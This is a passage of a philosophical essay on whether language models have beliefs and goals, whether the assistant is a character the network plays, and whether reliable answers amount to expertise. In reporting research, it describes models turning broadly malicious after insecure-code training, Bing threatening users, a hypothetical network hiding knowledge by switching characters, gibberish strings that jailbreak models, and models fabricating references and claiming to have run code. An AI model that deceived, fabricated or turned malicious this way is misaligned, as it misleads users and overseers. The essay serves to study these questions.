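List therefore adds that we should treat a system as making choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat fails this test. We could say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but describing it as a switch that responds to temperature explains its behaviour just as well. List also excludes a simple chess computer, because we can describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to every position. He concedes in a note that this description may still involve a goal if we can't state the rule without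 mentioning how the computer scores moves.

The coding agent also has such a rule, since its network assigns probabilities to the next token for every input. List would say that this rule is too complex to use in practice. But complexity alone doesn't justify describing the agent in terms of beliefs and desires. That description also has to predict the agent's behavior well. The weather is also too complex for us to predict in full, and attributing desires to it doesn't help us predict it.

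List's account of causal control gives a more exact test. A mental state makes the difference to an action if two things hold:

1. Without the state, the system would not perform the action.
2. With the state, it would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

For the coding agent, we can first change the code so that gift-card orders do pass through the basket file. The agent should then leave its original fix in place. Next, we can restore the original code and reword the request, and the agent should still move the fix to the basket file. A model that adapts to the code but chooses differently after a harmless rewording meets the first condition and fails the second.

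### The direct argument from what models do

Cappelen and Dever think this procedure starts in the wrong place. We know that other people have beliefs without first settling on a theory of belief or examining their brains, and Cappelen and Dever want to treat language models the same way. They start by observing, for example, that ChatGPT understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it. As with the diagnosis of Fabry disease, they treat the answer as an act, which requires intentions and the goal of carrying them out. They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their defence of minds in language models as exceptionally broad, since most participants in the debate argue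 about one capacity at a time. Their defence is neutral on consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever argue that if a language model answers questions correctly, we have evidence that it knows the answers. We give students exams on the same basis, and treating models differently needs a reason. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that answering questions is all there is to having a mind. A man found standing over a body with a knife may be innocent, but the knife is still evidence against him. Similarly, imaginary machines that converse without thinking show only that the evidence from conversation could mislead us.

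The argument depends on how reliable the initial observation is. Cappelen and Dever claim that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate well over 99%, because they hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a mindless object. *AI and World Models* (2026) says instead that people instinctively attribute minds to anything that can converse, and are highly unreliable when they do so. This objection does not prove that language models have no beliefs, but it identifies a weakness in the success rate, which is based on easy cases such as people and refrigerators. A system trained to continue human text produces the signs that people use to detect minds, so success with easy cases is little evidence that people judge language models correctly.

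Cappelen and Dever discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced replies with simple rules, and argue that it did not fool people for long. Their most persuasive example of someone it did fool is a vice-president who unknowingly exchanged messages with it, called the conversation ridiculous after four sentences and asked to talk in person. But that request suggests he still thought he was dealing with a human being and had noticed only that the conversation was bad.

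Cappelen and Dever often reverse their critics' arguments. If a critic says that answering questions requires a grasp of truth, and that models have none, they reply that models plainly answer questions and must therefore grasp truth. They compare this to a murder case in which the killer must have owned a gun and Smith has signed a confession, so we should conclude that Smith owned a gun. They acknowledge that this reasoning works only when the evidence for the starting point is stronger than the evidence against the conclusion. It therefore can't defend the claim that models answer questions against someone who has good reason to doubt it.

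### Text, prompts and memory

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that language models lack beliefs and goals because they can only produce text. They reply that Google's PaLM-E uses a language model to direct a robotic arm, and that text alone allows a great range of actions. A person who could act only by writing messages could still have beliefs and desires. This reply refutes the claim that text is too limited for agency, and it is even stronger for an LLM agent that can change files, but it does not show that any particular system has desires.

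Another objection is that a model's goals come from the prompt. An interpretationist can accept this, because Stalnaker's definition doesn't mention where a desire comes from. The harder question is whether we learn more by attributing a desire to the model than by reading the instruction. We would if the coding agent kept the price right in situations that the owner had not mentioned. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a related worry from Raphaël Millière, who argues that current post-training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Training, the developer's instructions and the user's request may conflict without any settled order of priority, in which case the agent's behaviour may not express a coherent set of desires.

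Cappelen and Dever argue that training can give a model aims, because it repeatedly strengthens weights that score well and weakens those that score badly, much as evolution keeps useful traits. But a spam filter has the same kind of training history, so that history alone doesn't distinguish an agent from a tool. Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth, because most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things. The philosopher Emma Borg argues instead that language models' standard is plausibility, because they produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths and then invent evidence for the falsehoods.

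List considers the objection that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison shows that an agent can be inactive at times, but a washing machine also waits for someone to start it, so whether a system is an agent depends on what it does while it is running.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe current LLM agents as starting every session with no memory of the last, so that they never build up a lasting set of beliefs. This is not true of agents that keep notes between sessions. Even without notes, an agent's weights carry the same general information into every session. An agent without notes does lack beliefs from its own experience in earlier sessions, such as that a particular owner's gift cards caused trouble last week, but this does not rule out beliefs within a session.

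### Whether a model can change its mind

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to change its mind. Her argument has two premises:

1. A system has a belief only if it ought to revise that belief in response to strong evidence against it.
2. A system ought to do something only if it can.

It follows that a state is not a belief if the system cannot revise it in response to strong evidence. This seems to rule out beliefs in language models, because their weights stay fixed after training.

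Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from the text in front of them. Cappelen and Dever give an example in which a user tells ChatGPT about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and says that he has drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT puts the probability that it is red at 99.9%. The user then says that the marble is small, and ChatGPT lowers the probability to 0%. Both answers are correct, since the only small marble is blue. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned from a series of examples much as an ideal probabilistic reasoner would.

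This reply has merit, but it covers only part of what we would normally call a model's beliefs. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which a person has even while thinking of something else. In a language model, the activations would hold the occurrent beliefs and the weights the dispositional ones. New evidence in a conversation changes only the activations. If a user tells a model that regulators have withdrawn a drug, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation, but it may recommend the drug again in a new one. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, if Helton is right, a model may have occurrent beliefs while its weights hold representations that guide it without being beliefs.

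Models also revise their answers easily, which is a problem for the view that they have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily alters their apparent beliefs, and that they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that accepts a correction may be responding to evidence or just going along with the user. A user could check this by contradicting a correct answer without giving a reason, and then contradicting it again with strong evidence. A model that has beliefs should change its answer much more readily when it is given the evidence.

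### Answers that shift with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in a question can produce very different behaviour. This makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies but don't think either settles the matter.

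They suggest first that each session may produce a different agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would then be two agents, and the chess player's lack of interest in poetry would not be a sign of confusion. This is plausible for a long coding session in which the same beliefs and desires explain hundreds of steps. But someone could defend any erratic system by dividing its behaviour into short enough pieces. For example, they could say that a faulty thermostat that switches at random has a new desire every few minutes. The reply therefore works only if the beliefs and desires we attribute early in a session predict what the system does later in it. It also does not help when a trivial rewording changes the agent's course mid-session.

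Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers. A model might believe one thing throughout and tell different users different things, in which case its inconsistency would be evidence of lying. This could be true, but a defender can explain any answer by claiming that the model expected it to please. To test the idea, researchers would have to specify in advance what the model expects each user to like, or show that an internal representation of the truth stays the same while the answers change.

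Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for representationalists to settle, partly because of the second test. Researchers can inspect every activation in a language model, which they cannot do with a human brain. Several teams have reported that models distinguish internally between true and false statements, though Levinstein and Herrmann argue that those studies are flawed. Even if researchers find such a distinction, they must also show that it guides the model's behaviour across differently worded prompts, because a representation that affects behaviour under only one wording does not function as a belief.

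## The view that the agent is a character the model produces

On this view, the agent in a conversation is the Assistant or some other persona, and the network is related to it roughly as a novelist is to a character. A network's answers change with the wording of a question, and different wordings may do this by bringing in different characters, each with its own beliefs and goals. The changes are harder to explain if the beliefs and goals belong to the network as a whole.

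### Predicting text by modelling its author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a network can predict text better if it works out what kind of person wrote it. Writers have beliefs and desires, which lead them to form intentions, which lead them to choose certain words. The network sees only the words. But to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to predict what else someone with this odd belief about a root vegetable would think. We can write the idea as a sum over possible authors:

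P(next token | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next token | author, text)

The first factor is how likely each kind of author is, given the text so far, and the second is how likely that kind of author is to use a particular token next. The network needn't carry out this calculation explicitly to behave roughly as if it did.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling their authors. When the network wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% were consistent with a B author, and the other 36% could only have come from the third kind. A probe could identify the kind of author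 from the activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial activations to their average for A articles, the network wrote like an A author 89% of the time. The network could therefore write like an author with consistent beliefs about this small world, even though it had no consistent beliefs of its own about it.

Real text is much messier, and Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of an author's beliefs and goals. One example is a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was favourable, although the network had never seen the star ratings. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value.

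### From authors to role play

Also in 2022, the pseudonymous forum writer janus described language models as simulators that can produce endlessly many characters, or simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to chatbots. Developers can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing a hidden description of a helpful assistant, and some sample dialogue, before the user's first message. The most plausible continuation is then what someone fitting that description would write. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the description. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for them after their conversations led it into roles learned from stories about rogue machines and rejected lovers.

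Shanahan and colleagues compare the network to an improvising performer because it keeps a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the text goes on. They illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. Generating the final reply several times, as with "Marion Starlight", may produce different objects that all fit the chatbot's earlier answers.

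They describe this test without giving results, and add that a chatbot could easily pass it by writing the object in a hidden note. Claude's plan to rhyme on "rabbit" also shows that a network can select something before writing it. Researchers therefore need to test case by case whether a model has committed to an object or a character.

### How post-training selects a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extends the idea to today's assistants. They claim no originality for it and credit Andreas, janus, Shanahan and the blogger nostalgebraist, among others. Their main addition is an account of what post-training does. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and it makes the characters who would have responded that way more probable. In its strictest form, this works like Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

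new P(character) ∝ old P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

As an invented example, suppose a network assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the careful programmer would introduce a certain security flaw 1% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 80%. After a single training example with the flaw, the probabilities of the three characters become about 20%, 61% and 18%. The careless programmer is now the most likely, but the malicious one has become 18 times more likely than before. This would explain why GPT-4o began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects after researchers trained it on insecure code.

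Developers specify only some of the Assistant's traits, and the network fills in the rest from its training text. Researchers once began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories about AI taking over the world, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded it. The continuation shows that the network draws on such stories to fill in the character. It is not evidence that Claude had this goal, because the researchers' wording called for a secret goal.

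### Experiments on how training generalises

Marks and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from training that changes a model in unexpected ways. In two studies from 2025, researchers changed the prompts in the insecure-code training so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The model then learned to write the same code without becoming broadly malicious. The formula predicts this, because a careful programmer would also write flawed code on request, so the example is weak evidence about the programmer's character. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also claimed that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s.

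A critic can object that these explanations came after the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if GPT-4o had remained harmless, supporters could have said they expected that too. The comparison with the unmodified model answers part of the objection, because the view predicts only that malice becomes more common than before. The objection is also weaker for the bird names, because few modern writers use them. But supporters of such an approximate theory still need to make predictions in advance.

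Some researchers have changed the training text about a character and tested whether the model's behaviour changed too. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never been shown an example. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the text for the first stage of training, and the finished assistants behaved better or worse to match. These results support the view more directly than the insecure-code results because the researchers changed only the description of the character.

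*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar test using a constitution, a document that sets out an assistant's values. The researchers included a persona with these values in the first stage of training, then removed from post-training every example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The finished assistant still cited those articles. But the early training reduced harmful behaviour only when the post-training examples matched the persona, so values in the base model don't automatically become the Assistant's values.

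Marks and colleagues also cite behaviour that seems to fit a human character. Claude explains sugar cravings by what "our ancestors" ate. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running vending machines told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This evidence is weaker, because a model that copied human phrases without representing any character might make the same claims.

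### What the activations show

If post-training selects a character, much of the Assistant should already exist in the base model. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful, professional human types lie near the Assistant's end. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that end, models seemed to lose their identity as AI assistants. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent Assistant-like people.

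Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a version of GPT-4o that behaved maliciously after narrow training, and found a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that controls this behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training drew on a type of character that already existed in the model.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks such directions for four character traits at successive points in the first stage of training of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Even directions extracted early in that stage could steer the same traits in the finished assistant. The researchers conclude that post-training only strengthens or weakens the traits. That goes beyond the evidence, since four traits are not a whole character and the Assistant may combine old traits in a new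 way.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes of base models detect emotion in a text as accurately as probes of post-trained models. The study presents this as direct support for the persona selection model, but detecting emotion in a text is different from producing a character who expresses it. The result does show that post-training did not create the information the probes use.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations from the first stage of training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is. Post-trained models also have some features of their own, such as ones for refusing requests, though these made up less than 1% of the features in one study. Partly for this reason, they think it goes too far to describe post-training as purely updating on evidence.

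### Mistakes that no character would make

Some behaviour seems not to belong to any character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that the sum was wrong, and then corrected itself. Optimised strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests, and it's hard to see why such a string would persuade a character.

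Marks and colleagues think their view can accommodate all of these cases. Just as a novelist who believes water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who says so, a network that can't count letters will produce an Assistant who can't either. They suggest the arithmetic answer came from two conflicting traits, a habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no sums and a tendency to be right. They compare the gibberish to getting the novelist drunk.

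These explanations are plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the view and other behaviour is put down to poor execution, few observations can count against it. To avoid this, the view's supporters would have to show independently that the network lacks the relevant ability. They can easily do this for counting letters by testing the base model, but it is harder for the sum, which Haiku had just done correctly.

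Marks and colleagues accept that the network stops producing the Assistant in a few cases. For example, when users ask a model to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can degenerate into text that resembles training data.

### Does anything beneath the persona have aims?

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot acts but does not act for itself, and that the network behind it has no agency at all. They add that this matters less once the character can send emails or use a bank account, because a user it cheats still loses money. The comparison with a novel fails here because a fictional character cannot do anything outside the story, whereas the Assistant's decisions, if we call them that, determine what an LLM agent does in the world. If there is agency here, the dispute is over whether all of it belongs to the character.

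On one view, the network is a neutral engine. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view and compare the network to the laws of physics, which govern people without using them for any purpose. The best argument for this view is that the network already has an easy way to produce goal-directed behaviour. During the first stage of training, it learned to model people with all kinds of goals, and post-training mostly requires conversations that such a person could have. Adapting an existing character should be easier than building a second agent from nothing, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for wings and flippers. Post-trained models also behave much like base models outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

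At the other extreme is the view that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. Its supporters picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The best evidence for some version of this view comes from an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a text where a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text broke off before the result, and the network continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. The network preferred the outcome that Claude favours across 50 versions of the text, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model typically gave each result about 50%.

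A strictly neutral engine would have predicted a fair coin. Defenders of the operating system view reply that post-training has spread the Assistant's traits to other characters. The network might also have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The coin experiment shows a bias, which isn't enough to establish an aim. For that, researchers would have to find the network taking different steps towards the same outcome in texts where the Assistant isn't speaking. The bias also matches the Assistant's preferences, so it doesn't support the idea that the Assistant is a mask over something with alien goals.

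A third possibility is that networks come to have aims of their own as developers train them more with reward. The best argument for this is that reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random starting weights. The first such aims might be simple. For example, a network rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters wants attention. Marks and colleagues describe how a network could also deceive users even if none of its characters lies. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could usually play Alice but switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. The system would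 then be hiding what it knows, even though Bob would be truthful in saying he doesn't know.

Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they present this as an impression and not a measurement. They expect that other kinds of agency would have more opportunity to develop if post-training grew much further. Reward might also change the Assistant until it resembles no character in the training text. There would then be little point in asking whether the aims belonged to the character or the network. Shanahan and colleagues suspected in 2023 that reinforcement learning might blur this distinction.

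### Asking for an expert

If the expert is a character, a prompt that introduces an expert should bring out better answers. Andreas discusses a test of this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully about them, and fell to less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these last two prompts contained information about the test questions, so the models must already have had the information they needed to answer many of the questions they got right only with the Professor Smith prompt.

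The title of professor may not have caused this improvement, because the prompt also included truthful sample answers and a statement that the professor wanted to be accurate. Andreas calls the biographical detail extraneous. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and avoiding those is a much lower standard than diagnosing a rare disease. To isolate the effect of the persona, researchers would have to change only the job title. They would also need to check the answer key, since a better answer can lose marks if the key is wrong.

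On the character view, naming an expert in the prompt should help a base model more than a modern assistant. A base model continues text from all kinds of writers, so naming an expert narrows the range considerably. Post-training has already made a knowledgeable Assistant the usual character, so telling it to be a physician may change little except its tone. If a modern assistant scored no better with such a prompt, that would be stronger evidence against expert prompts as a technique than against the character view.

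A character can easily show less knowledge than the network contains. Bob cannot discuss the 2024 Olympics, even though the network's weights contain the results, and an A author in the artificial encyclopedia leaves out everything that only B authors believe. A poor answer from one character is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the knowledge.

A character cannot show more expertise than the model has, because the same weights compute everything that any character writes. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and that can't look anything up. Asked for the current champions, it will name France, the winners in 2018. Prompting it to play a famous football commentator cannot supply the missing result, and it could name Argentina only by a lucky guess. The limit also depends on what the system can use besides its weights.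 A search engine can supply the missing fact, and writing out intermediate steps can let a model solve problems that it can't solve in one go.

A persona can still sound more expert than the network is. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the same answer many times to find out why a model said something false. If a model playing a physician names a different disease each time, it is probably making the diagnosis up. If it names the same wrong disease every time, the weights probably contain wrong information. A character who is deceiving the user may also be consistent, but is likely to give a different answer to a user who knows different facts about the case.

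## The view that reliable answers are enough for expertise

On one view, all that matters for expertise is whether a system reliably gives true answers about a subject. The system can be an expert even if it has no goals and nobody knows how it arrives at the answers. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about the burning pain in his hands probably does not care whether the network or one of its characters is answering, as long as the answer is right.

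### A definition based on truth

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two specialists who contradict each other, which first required him to define an expert. He based his definition on truth rather than reputation, so a popular quack is not an expert, though someone unknown may be. An expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. In a field where nearly everyone is badly wrong, someone could pass this test by avoiding a few common mistakes, so an expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs. Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. Finally, an expert must be able to use these beliefs to answer new questions correctly.

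Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so the simplest way to apply the definition to a model is to replace "beliefs" with "answers it would give". In an invented example with 1,000 questions about inherited diseases, a typical person has an opinion on only 50 and is right about 30, while a model answers all 1,000 and gets 940 right. The model gives far more true answers than the person, but also more false ones (60 against 20), because people have no beliefs about most of what they don't know, whereas a model usually produces an answer. Because of the "or" in the definition, the model could qualify on its true answers alone, but so might a babbler who answered every question and got 100 right. A better comparison is the proportion of correct answers, which is 94% for the model, 60% for the person and 10% for the babbler. The threshold is still necessary, since someone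 who knew only three facts about inherited diseases could score 100%.

This reading departs from what Goldman wrote, because he was describing people who know things. A physician who lies to all her patients is an expert by his definition, since she still has true beliefs, but counting her answers would disqualify her. A model's answers can also change with the wording of a question, so "the answer it would give" has to mean the answer it gives to every ordinary wording. The reading does fit his purpose, because a layperson who consults an expert wants true answers and cannot inspect anyone's beliefs. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018), he later argued that algorithms such as Google's search engine are experts, so he did not reserve the term for people.

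In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies the definition to language models and concludes that they can meet it. DuVall accepts that their "knowledge" may be a fiction, but thinks the definition depends mostly on how a system uses its information. The conclusion applies to one model and one field at a time, so a model that is an expert on organic chemistry may not be one on algebraic combinatorics, and a different model may not be an expert on either.

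### Comparing models with real experts

Models that make mistakes compare poorly with an ideal expert, but people can only consult real experts. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) compares models with the human specialists who advise democratic assemblies. These specialists misremember facts, hide their uncertainty behind authoritative claims and resist admitting mistakes, and simple algorithms outperform them at various tasks. They also have reasons to slant their advice, since interest groups reward convenient testimony and colleagues expect solidarity. Špecián cites a 2023 study by Kozlowski and Van Gunten in which stronger ideological commitment was associated with greater confidence on politically charged questions in economics.

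His other argument is that models are easier to consult than experts. Experts are scarce, especially in poorer countries, and those available have little time. Many find it hard to explain their subject to people without their background, and few will comment on a neighbouring field. A model answers at once, takes as many follow-up questions as the user has, and can explain how a finding in hydrology bears on a question in law.

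The argument about bias is weaker than it looks. A model has no career to protect, but a company with commercial interests trains it, and that training gives it values that affect what it emphasises. Špecián acknowledges this, and considers a mismatch between a model's values and its users' values a more fundamental danger than invented facts. He claims only that a model's biases do not follow financial or professional interests of its own, whereas a human adviser's biases may.

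The argument about access is a better reason to use models than to call them experts. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time but has time for only 20 of a patient's 100 questions, while a model answers all 100 and is right 80% of the time. The patient gets 18 true answers and 2 false ones from the specialist, and 80 true and 20 false from the model. The model may well be more useful, but the specialist is more reliable. A defender of the truth-linked view should therefore separate whether a model is an expert, which depends on how often it is right, from whether someone should consult it, which also depends on what else that person can consult.

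### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) explains several ways in which a system that learns by predicting what people write can surpass their knowledge.

A language model can combine the knowledge of many specialists. People tend to write about what they know, so a system that predicts the typical answer will answer a question about water like a hydrologist and a question about bugs like an entomologist. No single person specializes in every field. But the people who write most about a subject don't always know the most about it. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed their traits as if they were facts, because most text about star signs comes from people who believe in astrology.

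A system can also interpolate, which means working out an answer that lies between what different people know. Cunningham shows this with a small mathematical model, to which we can add numbers. Suppose the answer to every question in some field is a sum or difference of three hidden quantities, *a*, *b* and *c*. Anna has observed two answers and Ben has observed two:

- Anna knows that a + b + c = 10 and a − b + c = 4, from which she can work out that b = 3.
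- Ben knows that a + b + c = 10 and a + b − c = 6, from which he can work out that c = 2.

Neither Anna nor Ben can work out *a* − *b* − *c*, because she does not know *c* and he does not know *b*. A system that learns from both sets of records can subtract *b* twice and *c* twice from the total, which gives 10 − 6 − 4 = 0.

This works only if Anna and Ben limit their writing to what they have observed. Suppose they also publish guesses about everything else. Anna knows that *a* and *c* add up to 7 and, with no other information, guesses 3.5 for each. Ben guesses 4 for both *a* and *b*. Cunningham conjectures that the system would then learn the average of their views. It would answer −2.5 for *a* − *b* − *c*, and it would even get Anna's second question wrong, answering 3 when she knew the answer was 4.

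The mathematical model also assumes that the system always combines its information correctly, but a language model can store two facts and fail to combine them. Cunningham's evidence in 2023 was thin. He noted that GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, which made up about 0.02% of its training text, so it could probably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. But he could not think of a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

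### Three advisers and their errors

An imitator can also beat individuals by averaging out their errors. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether the others are. A client who goes with the majority gets the right answer if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

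The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no adviser is right more than 70% of the time. With eleven such advisers, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

A language model gets this benefit only if it picks the most common answer. If 70% of the people who discuss a question give the right answer, a model that predicts them perfectly assigns that answer a probability of 70%. If the model picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it will be right 70% of the time, like the people it imitates, whereas if it always picks the most probable answer, it will be right every time on questions of this kind. Cunningham therefore attributes the advantage to models that answer consistently.

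Shared errors reduce or remove the gain from pooling. If the three advisers all repeat what one textbook says, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70% of the time. If they repeat the textbook on half of the questions and judge independently on the other half, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Pooling does harm where most people are wrong. If each adviser is right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent advisers is right 35.2% of the time. Shared errors matter for language models because much of what people write repeats what other people wrote, so a thousand web pages may contain only a few independent judgements.

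The same reasoning suggests that a weaker judge can improve a stronger judge's answers if the two make mistakes on different questions. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) examines this in neuroscience, where language models predict study outcomes better than people do.

Imitation alone cannot supply an observation that nobody recorded. If a physician notices something about her patients but never writes it down, a model trained on her reports lacks that information. Imitation also cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes, unless something else in the training text conflicts with it. To correct such a mistake, a system needs a check that does not depend on human opinion. Programs that learned chess by playing against themselves had one, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Post-training can provide a similar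 check in mathematics or programming, where a computer can verify many answers, but such a check is harder to provide for questions about a rare disease.

### Would an encyclopedia be an expert?

A good medical encyclopedia contains far more truths about disease than most people know, and few falsehoods. If expertise depended only on the number of true and false statements, the encyclopedia would be an expert on medicine, which seems absurd.

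In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva (2022) makes the related argument that a person can have many true beliefs about a subject without being an expert. Anyone who has taken a college chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people, but not every such student is an expert. Requiring an expert to know more than 99.99% of people wouldn't solve the problem, because a layperson might acquire a great many true beliefs about cosmology by reading books, and Fileva would still not call her an expert. She concludes that expertise requires deeper understanding and an ability to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on other experts.

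A defender of the truth-linked view can reply with the last part of Goldman's definition. An encyclopedia contains answers only to the questions its editors anticipated. If a patient has symptoms of two diseases, the reader has to find both articles and work out how one disease might hide the other. The well-read layperson has the same limitation if she can only repeat what the books say. If she could answer new questions about cosmology as reliably as a cosmologist, it would be much less obvious that she was not an expert.

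Language models do better than encyclopedias by this standard. DuVall gives the example of telling a model to assume that lead melts at 100°C, instead of about 327.5°C, and asking what else would follow. The model can list consequences, although few people have had reason to write about them. This is only modest evidence of expertise, because nobody can look up whether the consequences are right. Predicting the results of neuroscience studies is a better test if those results were not in the training text, because each prediction can be checked against the study's actual result.

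The reply fits less well with the claim that Google's search engine is an expert. A search engine responds to new questions, but mostly by finding pages that other people wrote. If finding the right page is enough, an encyclopedia with a good index nearly qualifies as an expert. If an expert must also draw conclusions from the page, a language model has a better claim to expertise than a traditional search engine.

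### When false answers outweigh true ones

The definition counts true and false beliefs but doesn't weight them by importance. A model might give a hundred correct answers about a drug and one wrong answer about the dose, and the wrong one might kill someone. False answers from a model are also dangerous because they read as smoothly as true ones. Špecián notes that the models of 2024 sounded no less confident when they invented references or legal precedents, and sometimes defended the inventions when users questioned them.

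The comparison also depends on how much harm false answers do. The specialist gives 18 true answers and 2 false ones, and the model gives 80 true and 20 false. If a false answer does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the specialist's advice is worth 18 − 6 = 12 and the model's is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If a false answer does four times as much harm, the specialist's advice is worth 10 and the model's is worth 0. The patient should then prefer the specialist, even though the specialist will leave most questions unanswered.

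Defenders of the view can accept all of this. It means reliability must be higher where errors do more harm, and we already expect more from a surgeon than from a film critic. It also means a model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong could be more of an expert than one that answers everything. Human experts make confident mistakes too, so the objection counts against a particular model only if its errors are more frequent or more harmful than theirs.

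### Whether a novice can tell

Even if a model is right 95% of the time, its user can't tell which 5% of its answers are wrong, because someone who could would not need to ask. Goldman describes the same difficulty with human experts. A novice has no opinions in the field that she can use to check theirs, so she has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether an expert can answer a rival's objections.

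DuVall points out that this evidence is nearly useless with a language model. A human expert who can't answer an objection well will often fall silent, so a ready reply is some sign of competence, but a model has a ready reply to almost anything, whether or not the reply is true. A track record would be better evidence. However, Fileva argues that laypeople usually can't find out an expert's track record, and should rely on training, professional positions and recognition by other experts. They can't judge a model this way because it has no comparable career.

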